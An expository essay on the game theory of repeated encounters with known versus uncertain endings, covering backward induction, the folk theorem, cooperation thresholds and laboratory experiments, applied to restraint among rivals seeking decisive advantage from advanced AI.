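# Uncertain endings and cooperation: whether not knowing when the last encounter will come keeps restraint alive

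## The last-round problem and why an uncertain end might solve it

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each can base a move on what the other did in earlier rounds. Economists, biologists and students of international relations use such games to explain why selfish parties keep promises that no court enforces. The parties expect that if they cheat now, others will treat them worse later. Game theorists call this influence of expected later rounds on present behaviour the shadow of the future. One of its effects is reputational restraint, which means holding back from a profitable aggressive act to avoid worse treatment from others afterwards.

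Fear of later punishment can't restrain anyone in the last round, because no round follows it. If everyone knows which round is last, a short argument suggests that this fear stops restraining them in all the earlier rounds too. The classic solution is an end whose timing nobody knows. How well this works matters most for a decisive encounter, one whose outcome may leave the loser, and perhaps everyone else, unable to punish the winner later. A war of conquest can be like that, and some people expect the arrival of very advanced AI to be like that. The question is therefore whether the prospect of others' later responses can restrain an actor tempted to seize an advantage when one encounter may settle everything.

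### The prisoner's dilemma, played three times

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game that fits this problem. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since each player then averages 2.5 a round.

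Now suppose they play three times and the number of rounds is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Backward induction means working out rational play from the last round back to the first. In round 3 nothing follows, so both players defect and get 1 each. They do this even if both have cooperated until then, because past play doesn't change the payoffs of round 3. In round 2, both know that round 3 will bring them 1 each whatever they do now. This adds 1 to every number in the table, so defecting yields 6 rather than 4 if the other player cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if the other player defects. Both therefore defect. In round 1, the two remaining rounds add a fixed 2, the comparisons become 7 against 5 and 3 against 2, and both defect again. Each finishes with 3 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have given each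 of them 9.

What about threats? Take a partner who cooperates until crossed and then defects for the rest of the game. Crossing this partner in round 1 brings 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is less than 9, so the threat works early on. It fails in round 3, where a defection brings the total to 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. A partner who foresees this will stop cooperating one round sooner, and then it pays to defect one round sooner than that:

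| Rounds in which the partner cooperates, unless crossed | Best reply | Total from the best reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Defect in round 3 | 11 |
| 1 and 2 | Defect from round 2 on | 9 |
| 1 only | Defect from round 1 on | 7 |
| None | Defect from round 1 on | 3 |

The best reply in each row becomes the plan that the other player has to answer in the next row, and the process stops only when nobody cooperates at all. In theory, cooperation unravels in the same way whether the game has three rounds or a thousand.

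The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) reports that real players behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of indeterminate length, except in the final few rounds. The entry attributes this to unrealistic assumptions in the induction, which requires each player to keep expecting the other to defect next time even after a long unbroken run of cooperation. A little doubt is enough to break the induction. If a player thinks there is some chance that the other simply copies the partner's last move, there are equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) in which both cooperate until close to the end. There are also many uncooperative equilibria, so such doubt makes cooperation possible but is not enough to predict it.

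### A reputation with many counterparts

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten showed that a reputation with many partners can unravel in the same way as a bargain with one, even though whoever cheats the first partner may lose all the later ones. Rosenthal (1981) restates his example in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide in a fixed order, and each knows everything that happened in the earlier towns. A rival that stays out gets 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

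The chain wants to be known for price wars, because it earns 3 more in a town where it scares off the rival than in one where it shares the market. But after town 20 there are no more rivals to deter, so the chain will share there, and the rival, expecting this, enters. A price war in town 19 therefore can't deter anyone, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain earns 40 in total. If it had scared off the first 17 rivals and shared with the last three, it would have earned 91.

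The last-round problem undermines promises just as it undermines price wars. Suppose one actor plays a prisoner's dilemma with 20 partners in turn, each of whom can inspect its record. The twentieth partner knows that no one will consult the record afterwards, so it expects the actor to defect and defects too, however clean the record is. The actor then has nothing to lose by cheating the nineteenth partner, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier partner.

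Selten did not expect well-informed people to act on this reasoning. Rosenthal's explanation is that people are never quite sure what someone else will do. In one of Rosenthal's examples, you can take a sum of money or let a stranger choose between nothing for both of you and a million dollars for you plus one dollar for themselves. A sensible stranger would take the dollar, but most of the people Rosenthal asked would still accept a sure sum below a million rather than rely on the stranger.

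Small doubts like this grow as one reasons backwards. Rosenthal analyses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass the move on, and each is more likely to pick the better option the larger its advantage. The player stops with probability 0.9 at the last move and 0.78 one move earlier, and further back still the players are certain to pass. By similar reasoning, Rosenthal expects the chain store to deter a large share of its rivals.

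That is some comfort for anyone relying on reputation, though I wouldn't stretch it to a decisive encounter.

The doubt in the million-dollar example makes people take the safe option instead of trusting a stranger. In a prisoner's dilemma, the safe option is to defect, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1.

### What an uncertain end changes

The other way out keeps the players as rational as before but removes the known last round. This idea is as old as the dilemma itself. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash wrote ten sentences of comments on a draft of their report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with a fixed chance of ending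 after each round. He also described the strategy now called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until anyone defects and then always defect, and pointed out that it is an equilibrium when the end is random.

Game theorists call a game indefinitely repeated if it ends at random and the players never know in advance which round will be the last. Suppose that a die decides after every round whether there will be another. Someone who defects on a grim-trigger partner gains 2 at once, by getting 5 instead of 3, and then loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. Backward induction cannot start, because the players never know in any round that the later loss will be zero. The expected loss outweighs the gain if the probability of another round is above an exact threshold set by the payoffs. Constant defection is still an equilibrium too, so a random end makes restraint possible,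 but the players still have to coordinate on it.

"Nobody knows when it will end" can mean several things, though, and they do not all protect cooperation.

An uncertain end most plainly means that the players don't know the date of the last encounter, but that alone doesn't stop the induction. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed in 1983 that it still runs if the players share knowledge of some latest possible date. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years. Shopkeeper and customer can therefore agree that they will never reach a trillion transactions. They would cheat in the trillionth, so they would cheat in the one before, and so on back to today's. It's hard to believe that anyone reasons like this over a trillion steps, but much easier to believe over five or ten, so a shared conviction that a matter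 "will be settled by 2035 at the latest" could do real damage to cooperation.

Players may also doubt whether the decisive encounter will come at all. The die does not model this doubt, because a game with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round is certain to stop eventually and has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of outlasting 50 rounds. Two rival governments might think it as likely as not that AI never gives either of them the upper hand. Each then has a reason to keep a clean record, which would still be valuable if relations carried on. That reason weakens as evidence grows that the encounter is coming.

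Uncertainty about when the game will end does not sustain restraint in the last round if players can recognize that round when they reach it. Suppose the die is rolled before each round instead of after it, and both players see the result. The date of the end is as unpredictable as before, but players in the last round now know where they are. They take 5 instead of 3 because there is no later round in which the other player could retaliate.

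### Advanced AI as the decisive encounter

In AI the problem comes up mostly in connection with threats. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore past wrongs. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, so each agent benefits from committing first. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI agents or their human overseers may similarly rush to commit to carrying out threats. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. If both commit without knowing that the other has, they crash. Handing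 the commitment to a machine makes the problem worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which also leaves no one to stop a mistaken one.

Reputation is the obvious answer, and Kokotajlo accepts it for ordinary stakes. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if that invites more bullying later. But Kokotajlo argues that among advanced AI systems, the stakes may be too high, or the reputational effects too weak, for this to hold. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and they may not believe there are other powerful agents around who will remember a show of weakness. Repetition also doesn't always favour the peaceful side. The chain store wanted a reputation for aggression, and Kokotajlo notes that an agent that commits first can extract a great deal even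 in a repeated game. Kokotajlo describes the post's claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and doesn't estimate how high the stakes must be before reputation fails.

Others think that advanced AI would meet any such threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *counter considerations on ai arms races*. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how one might arise: the first group to automate AI research turns a small lead into a large one, uses it to interfere with its rivals' projects, and converts it into economic and then military dominance. In *the free world must prevail* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that any arms control equilibrium around the arrival of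 superintelligence "seems extremely unstable", because breaking out of it is too easy and the fear that the other side will do so is too great.

Uncertainty about the date does not answer this forecast, because the forecast depends on governments recognizing what they could lose. Aschenbrenner argues that once the American and Chinese governments take AI seriously enough to want a safety treaty, they will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. The forecast also depends on the winner having nobody left to fear, and the evidence for that is thinner. Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. The lead decided the war, but the winners still had to consider how allies, trading partners and other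 nuclear powers saw them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove even that check, by finding and disabling an opponent's nuclear forces, but offers only a sketch of how this might happen.

Rivals can also try to prevent a single encounter from deciding everything. While ordinary rounds last, they might split a large prize into many small ones, or agree to inspections that reveal a breakout early, so that there is still something to lose after each breach.

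## How a constant chance of ending works

A player who cheats has more to lose when another round is more likely. In the simplest case, the chance of another round is the same after every round. This chance is called the continuation probability, written δ (delta). The chance that the present round is the last is the hazard of ending, h, so h = 1 − δ. If the players roll a die after each round and stop when it lands on six, h is 1/6 and δ is 5/6.

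### A random end works like impatience

Suppose two players cooperate for as long as the game lasts and get 3 points a round. They are certain to play round 1. They reach round 2 with probability δ, round 3 with probability δ², and so on, so each can expect a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Economists write down exactly the same sum for an impatient player in a game that never ends, who values a point in the next round at only δ points now. In that setting they call δ the discount factor. The two situations are therefore equivalent for anyone who cares only about the expected total, and theorems about impatient players in endless games carry over to games that may stop at any moment. (Real people respond to the two slightly differently, as Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, found.)

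Players who face a random end can also be impatient. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, combines the two into one number, an effective δ of (1 − h)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the player's discount rate per round. A 10 per cent hazard and a 5 per cent discount rate give 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. A leader who cares little about the next decade is therefore as hard to restrain as one who doubts that relations will last that long.

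Counting 1 for each round instead of 3 gives the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly 8 rounds with one that lasts 8 rounds on average, which requires a hazard of one in eight. After seven rounds, the fixed game has one round left, while the random game, if it is still going, is expected to last another 8. Because the hazard is constant, the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same however long the players have played, so a plan worth following in round 1 is also worth following in round 100.

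Rasmusen adds that a lump sum paid when the game stops doesn't change how people play, because they can't control when it stops. The same is true of a disaster that strikes everyone equally, whatever they have done. A decisive encounter is different because what each side gets depends on what it does in that encounter.

### The grim-trigger threshold

Game theorists label the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with letters: T (temptation) for the 5, R (reward) for the 3, P (punishment) for the 1 and S (the sucker's payoff) for the 0.

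Anyone who cheats a grim-trigger partner gains T − R = 2 at once, then loses R − P = 2 in each later round that takes place. The chances of those later rounds are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

T − R ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, this is 2/4, or 0.5. The totals on each side of the threshold look like this:

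| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Total from cooperating throughout | Total from cheating at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

The threshold is low. A game that lasts two rounds on average is just long enough to support cooperation, though in theory a game known to last exactly a thousand rounds supports none. Waiting before defecting doesn't help, since the comparison is the same in every round. The threat is also credible, because once each player expects the other to defect for ever, defecting is the best either can do.

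The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In the experiment by Fréchette and Yuksel, a player who cheated a cooperator got 48 points, and players who both defected got 20 each. The threshold was 0.29 when players who both cooperated got 40 each, and 0.86 when they got 24.

In this game, a harsher punishment could not deter cheating at a lower δ. A player who defects in every round gets at least 1 each time, whatever the other does, so no punishment can push anyone below that. Grim trigger already holds a cheater to exactly 1 in every round from the next one on. No other punishment can deter cheating where grim trigger fails, so 0.5 is the exact limit for cooperation in every round.

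More forgiving punishments need a higher δ. Suppose both players defect for two rounds after a breach and then go back to cooperating. The cheat loses 2 in each of two rounds instead of in every later round, so δ has to be at least 0.62. With three rounds of punishment, the minimum is 0.54. One round is never enough, because the loss comes later and may not come at all.

Partial cooperation can survive below δ = 0.5. The players might take turns defecting while the other cooperates, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, and both defect permanently if anyone breaks the pattern. The player due to be exploited could defect and get 1 now instead of 0, but would lose the 5 due next round and on all later turns. This arrangement holds from δ = 0.25, by the same kind of calculation that Fréchette and Yuksel use for their game. Together the players get 5 points a round instead of the 6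 they would get by cooperating. They also have to agree on who defects first, and below 0.5 that player can expect more than steady cooperation would bring, at the other's expense.

### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

The same logic applies well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), players punish any departure from an agreed pattern of play by returning permanently to an equilibrium of the single game. If players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome that gives everyone more than that equilibrium does. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) extended the result to any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff and the equilibrium payoff are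 both 1, so the extension adds nothing there. Such results are called folk theorems.

The extension matters when punishing hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher gets −2 in each round of punishment while the target gets 0. The punisher will only punish under threat of something worse, and whoever carries out that threat must face a still bigger one, without end. Longer and longer punishments could make this work for infinitely patient players, but not for players who discount the future, because penalties far in the future count for too little. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players keep each other's payoffs as low as they can for a set number of rounds and then return to the agreed pattern, restarting the count if either deviates during those rounds.

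With three or more players, there must also be a way to reward some without rewarding everyone equally, so that those who lose by punishing can be compensated. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the theorem can fail when all players always receive the same payoff. A coalition faces a practical version of this problem if punishing a cheat would hurt its own members.

Sustaining cooperation this way requires players to be patient and to see each other's breaches. Suppose that a partner notices each breach with probability q, never raises a false alarm, and keeps cooperating after a breach they miss. The expected punishment shrinks in proportion to q, and the threshold for δ in the running example becomes 1/(1 + q). If the partner notices half of all breaches, δ has to be at least 0.67. If the partner notices one in ten, it has to be at least 0.91. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus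 Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove more generally that discounting and the precision of monitoring together limit how strong the players' incentives can be.

Even when both conditions hold, the folk theorem shows only which outcomes are possible. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium at every δ, including 0.99, because a player facing someone who always defects can do no better than defect too. Very unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. One player might defect in three rounds out of every five while the other always cooperates, giving them average payoffs of 4.2 and 1.2 a round. The exploited player still gets more than the 1 a round that permanent mutual defection would bring, so patient players can keep this up indefinitely.

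Rasmusen proves that if players are patient enough, any pattern of moves over any finite number of rounds is consistent with some equilibrium. Ten years of restraint could therefore belong to an equilibrium in which restraint continues or to one in which both sides plan to defect in the eleventh year, and we can't tell which from the track record alone. Rasmusen concludes that anyone who favours a particular equilibrium must explain why players would end up in it, as well as show that it exists.

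### The risk-dominance threshold

The grim-trigger threshold assumes that each player is sure of the other's plan. Since permanent defection is always an equilibrium too, a cautious player has reason to doubt that the partner will play grim trigger. Cooperation is called risk dominant if grim trigger is still the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect.

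At δ = 0.6, the sums come out exactly even. Grim trigger earns an expected 7.5 against another grim-trigger player. Against a constant defector it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which comes to 1.5. Always defecting earns 6.5 against grim trigger and 2.5 against another defector. Both plans average 4.5. The general condition is

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S),

which is 3/5 in the running game. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who merely gives the partner even odds of cooperating would do better to defect.

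The confidence that a cooperator needs falls quickly as δ rises. At 0.5 the player must be certain that the partner will play grim trigger, but the required confidence drops to 50 per cent at 0.6, 20 per cent at 0.75 and about 6 per cent at 0.9. A grim-trigger player who has misjudged the partner loses only one point compared with defecting from the start, while the potential gain from cooperation grows with the expected length of the game.

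*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives the stricter threshold from axioms and finds that it predicts laboratory behaviour well. One reason is that it takes account of S, the payoff from cooperating with someone who defects. S doesn't appear in the grim-trigger threshold because a player who defects alone never receives it, but anyone deciding whether to cooperate at all has to consider it. If S were −5 instead of 0, the grim-trigger threshold would stay at 0.5 while the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.8. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) finds, in data pooled from many experiments, that people cooperate less when S is worse, though many still defect when cooperation is risk dominant.

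*Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) offers another reason. Above the same threshold, there is an equilibrium that survives small disturbances to the payoffs and occasional errors in observing moves. Players in this equilibrium cooperate after both have cooperated, defect after both have defected, and choose at random after one has cooperated and the other has defected. But the threshold may not suit rivals who can talk before they play. For them, *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposes a different critical δ and finds it useful for predicting cooperation.

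For rivals over advanced AI, S is the payoff to the side that holds back while the other races ahead. If that side expects to fall behind permanently, the stricter threshold may be impossible to meet even though the grim-trigger threshold is easily met.

### How long is a round?

People usually state the chance of a decisive event per year, but the δ in these formulas is a chance per round. A round has no fixed length in calendar time. It lasts until players can respond to each other, so the effective round is the time between a breach and the first response to it. If a government secretly breaks an agreement to limit AI training, the effective round includes the time its rivals take to discover the breach, convince themselves that the evidence is sound, and agree on what to do.

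With a hazard of 20 per cent a year, the encounters have an 80 per cent chance of continuing through the year. If a response comes within a month, δ is the twelfth root of 0.8, or about 0.98. If it takes a year, δ is 0.8. The table compares these values with those for a hazard of 50 per cent a year.

| Time until the first response | δ at a 20 per cent yearly hazard | δ at a 50 per cent yearly hazard |
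| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Six months | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| One year | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Two years | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Three years | 0.51 | 0.13 |

With the running payoffs and a yearly hazard of 20 per cent, cooperation remains risk dominant if the response comes within about two years and three months, and remains an equilibrium up to about three years and one month. At 50 per cent, these limits fall to about nine months and exactly one year. Governments may be able to do little about the hazard, but they can respond faster. Cutting the delay from a year to six months raises δ as much as cutting the yearly hazard from 20 per cent to about 11.

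Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, confirm that when players see every move perfectly, more patience, shorter periods between moves and faster reporting all help cooperation in the same way. When players see moves only imperfectly, more patience still helps, but if players are already patient, shorter periods and faster reporting make cooperation harder. Very short periods provide little evidence, so players who react to the evidence from each one will often punish someone who has done nothing wrong. For example, an inspectorate that raises an alarm every day on weak evidence could do worse than one that waits for a month of data.

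Quick responses also help only if the gain from a breach builds up gradually and can be cut short. Some gains come all at once. A state that steals a rival's most advanced AI model has the whole model, even if the rival retaliates the next morning. Suppose that retaliation takes 2 points a year from the thief. At a 20 per cent yearly hazard, relations last another four and a half years or so on average, so the thief can expect to lose about 9 points in total. A theft that brings more than that leaves the thief better off, however fast the rival responds.

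## What people do when the end is random and when it is known

If the theory is right, people should cooperate more in a game that might continue after any round than in one of the same average length whose last round they know. In most experiments they do, though the gap is often small at the start of a game and widens as the known last round approaches. The gap also tends to grow as people gain experience, and it can vanish or reverse when players can respond to each other within a second or two.

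### The first random endings in the laboratory

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan brought random endings into the laboratory in 1978. After each round, chance decided whether there would be another, with a continuation probability of 0.105, 0.5 or 0.895. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, reports that the share of the 121 participants who cooperated in the first round rose with the continuation probability, from 19 to 30 to 36 per cent. In 1983 Roth and Murnighan tried twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma on 252 people. This time the shares were 18, 37 and 29 per cent, so a smaller share cooperated at the highest probability than at the middle one.

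Neither experiment is a good test. The participants were really playing against the experimenter, who followed either grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The participants also competed for prizes. Dal Bó (2002), in an earlier version of the same paper, explains that the best player in the 1978 experiment won a single $10 prize, while in 1983 the two highest scorers in each session won $40 and $20. One participant could win money only if another missed out, which is a poor way to study gains that both sides can share.

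Even in a well-run experiment of this kind, more cooperation at a high δ could come from the length of the game rather than its uncertain end. A higher δ makes games longer, and people cooperate more in longer games even when they know exactly which round is last.

### Fixed and random games of the same length

Dal Bó separated the two explanations by matching each random game with a fixed game of the same expected length. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs through computers and earned about $19 each. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game continued. The average length was four rounds at δ = 3/4 and two at δ = 1/2. In the other half, the students knew that they would play exactly four rounds or exactly two. All sessions also included one-round games. Nobody met the same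 partner twice, and the order of partners ensured that nobody's conduct could influence how later partners treated them.

The table shows the percentage of students who cooperated in each round of the longer games. It excludes the first three games of each type, when the students were still learning how to play.

| Round | Exactly four rounds | Random end, δ = 3/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34.6 | 46.2 |
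| 2 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 34.6 |

Over all rounds, cooperation averaged 21 per cent with the fixed end and 38 per cent with the random one. In the known last round, it fell to the level of the one-round games, 9 to 10 per cent. The students seem to have expected this, because they already cooperated less in round 1 than with the random end. The shorter games followed the same pattern, with 31 per cent cooperating in round 1 at δ = 1/2 and 13 per cent when there were exactly two rounds.

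Dal Bó ran an additional experiment to check whether people cooperate under a random end because they overestimate how long the game will last. When asked to estimate the length of a random game, 93 per cent of people gave the correct number or a lower one.

The random games also allow a direct look at δ. Cooperation rose from 9 per cent in one-round games to 27 per cent at δ = 1/2 and 38 per cent at δ = 3/4. Dal Bó then went further and tested the grim-trigger threshold itself, using two sets of payoffs that look much alike:

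| | Game A | Game B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defecting on a cooperator (T) | 100 | 100 |
| Both cooperate (R) | 65 | 75 |
| Both defect (P) | 35 | 45 |
| Cooperating with a defector (S) | 10 | 10 |
| Grim-trigger threshold for δ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Risk-dominance threshold for δ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in game B but not in game A. As theory predicts, the undergraduates who played the games both cooperated more often in game B (19 per cent of rounds) than in game A (3 per cent). The risk-dominance threshold is the same in both games, so it can't explain the difference.

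With a random end and an average of four rounds (δ = 3/4), people went from rarely cooperating to cooperating a bit more than a third of the time. Cooperation passes both thresholds in both games at this δ, yet both players defected in almost half of all rounds and both cooperated in only a fifth to a quarter of them.

A longer expected future can produce more cooperation, provided that partners stay together. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which pairs with a δ of 0.9 cooperated 55 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when everyone was randomly given a new partner after each round. Both groups could expect many more rounds, but a cheat who moves on to strangers has no reputation to lose. In a more complicated game, where people contributed to a shared project without knowing the others' costs of contributing, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal found that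 a δ of 0.9 raised contributions only from 29 to 40 per cent.

### A null result from forty pairs of players

In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (2004; journal version 2012), Normann and Wallace compared four ways of ending a game and found no significant difference in average cooperation. Eighty students took part at Royal Holloway, University of London, each playing one game of at least 22 rounds with a single partner. Some pairs knew that round 22 was the last, while others knew only that there would be at least 22 rounds. For the remaining pairs, the game ended at random after round 22, with a probability of continuing of either 1/6 or 5/6.

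Over the first 22 rounds, the pairs with the known end cooperated 42 per cent of the time and those with the unspecified end 51 per cent. The pairs with random endings cooperated 60 per cent of the time at 1/6 and 61 per cent at 5/6.

These numbers go in the direction the theory predicts, and the gap between the known and random endings is slightly larger than Dal Bó's 17 points. But the experiment had too few pairs to detect it. There were ten for each ending, and they varied widely. Among the pairs with the known end, one cooperated 44 times out of a possible 44, and another cooperated once. The pair totals imply a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of the random end at 5/6 that runs from 16 points less cooperation to 55 points more, so the result isn't evidence that endings don't matter.

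The near-identical figures for the two random endings are harder to reconcile with the theory. With these payoffs the grim-trigger threshold is 0.31, so a continuation probability of 1/6 is too low to support cooperation after round 22, and backward induction should then rule it out in the earlier rounds too. But people with a five-in-six chance of stopping after round 22 cooperated about as much as people with a one-in-six chance. Perhaps they gave little thought to a risk that was 20 rounds away. They might have learnt to consider it if they had played more than once.

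Normann and Wallace found that a known end had one clear effect, a significant fall in cooperation in rounds 20 to 22. The other endings produced no comparable drop.

### Contributions in groups of four

Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) ran the most recent of these comparisons, using groups of four. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, 180 students at William & Mary each received five tokens in every round. A student earned $1 for each token kept. Each token put into the common pot paid every member 50 cents, so it earned the group $2 but left the contributor 50 cents worse off than keeping it. Some groups played exactly six rounds and others exactly eleven. For the rest, a roll of a six-sided die ended the game with probability 1/6 after each round, which gives an average of six rounds.

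Students in the random games contributed an average of 2.72 tokens a round, compared with 2.07 in the two kinds of fixed-length game combined. The differences between the three conditions were not significant in the first five rounds, but the known endings then began to lower contributions. In round 6, their last, the six-round groups gave 1.08 tokens, while the eleven-round groups gave 2.07 and the random groups 2.20. By round 11, contributions in the eleven-round groups had fallen to 0.48.

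The eleven-round games separate the effect of a long future from that of an uncertain one. Groups in these games contributed 1.88 tokens a round, the least of all. If length drove contributions, they should have contributed more than groups expecting six rounds.

In the fixed games, students gave more after the rest of their group had given more, but Anderson and colleagues found no such response in the random games. This is hard to square with the usual explanation that a random end works by making punishment credible. People in the random games may have cooperated out of a general sense that the relationship was worth keeping up, without watching closely for breaches. The evidence is weak at best, because the contrast with the eleven-round groups is statistically clear in only one of the two models they fitted.

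### When players can respond almost instantly

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, found the opposite of Dal Bó's result. Their 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, could switch between cooperating and defecting six or seven times a second by touching a screen. Each player earned 1 point a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points a second and the cooperator lost 2. Everyone played 23 games, each with a new partner. Each game lasted either exactly 20 or 60 seconds, or a random time that averaged 20 or 60 seconds.

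In the 60-second games, people cooperated 66 per cent of the time with a fixed end and 67 per cent with a random one. In the 20-second games, they cooperated 63 per cent of the time with a fixed end and 52 per cent with a random one. The medians were further apart, at 79 and 47 per cent.

People defected as a known end approached, but they learnt to defect later. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before it in the last five. Backward induction would suggest that they would learn to defect earlier.

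Fast responses explain why the known end did so little harm. Participants took about 1.6 seconds to answer a defection. A random game with an average length of 20 seconds has about a 92 per cent chance of lasting another 1.6 seconds, so δ for one effective round is 0.92. With these payoffs, that is well above both the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold of 0.75. Whether the end is random or known, a player who defects gains briefly and then loses the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game.

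The reason a random end should make matters worse is less obvious. A player who defects from the start against someone who cooperates until the other player defects earns about 3 points in total before the partner responds, while a cooperator in the same position could expect 20. Those totals are nearly the same for fixed and random games. But some random games stop after a second or two, and in those a defector earns close to 2 points per second. Averaged over games, the defector earns 0.48 points per second in the short random games and 0.14 in the short fixed ones, while mutual cooperation always earns 1.

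Bigoni and colleagues suggest that people learn from past earnings. Someone who judged strategies by what they had earned per second would need to think a partner 48 per cent likely to cooperate before trying cooperation in the short random games, but only 14 per cent likely in the short fixed ones. Someone who compared expected total earnings would need to think a partner about 15 per cent likely to cooperate in either. The random end therefore had little effect on the incentives, but it made the benefits of cooperation harder to discover. Even in the last five games, about 15 per cent of players in the short random condition were still using strategies that open with defection, compared with 1 to 7 per cent in the other conditions.

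To check this, Bigoni and colleagues ran more sessions in which the games had the same varied lengths as the short random ones, but players knew each game's length in advance. Cooperation was 57 per cent, about midway between the other two conditions. They conclude that unpredictability reduced cooperation more than variation in length did. That conclusion depends on adjusting for participants' characteristics, because in the raw averages the two factors had roughly equal effects.

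Cooperation may have outlasted a known end in the ferry trade across the English Channel. Two companies dominated the trade, and both knew that the Channel Tunnel would soon take much of their business. They raised their prices substantially, although the theory of repeated games predicts that they would start undercutting each other. Bigoni and colleagues offer their findings as a plausible explanation, since each company could quickly match the other's price cuts. Another possible explanation is that the companies no longer feared that regulators would step in.

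### Why the experiments disagree

Side by side, the results conflict less than their headlines do.

| Experiment | Games each person played | Cooperation with a known end | Cooperation with a random end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dal Bó, four rounds | 5 to 10 of each type | 21% | 38% |
| Normann and Wallace, 22 rounds or more | 1 | 42% | 60–61% |
| Anderson and colleagues, six rounds | 1 | 45% of tokens | 54% of tokens |
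| Anderson and colleagues, eleven rounds | 1 | 38% of tokens | |
| Bigoni and colleagues, 20 seconds | 23 | 63% | 52% |
| Bigoni and colleagues, 60 seconds | 23 | 66% | 67% |

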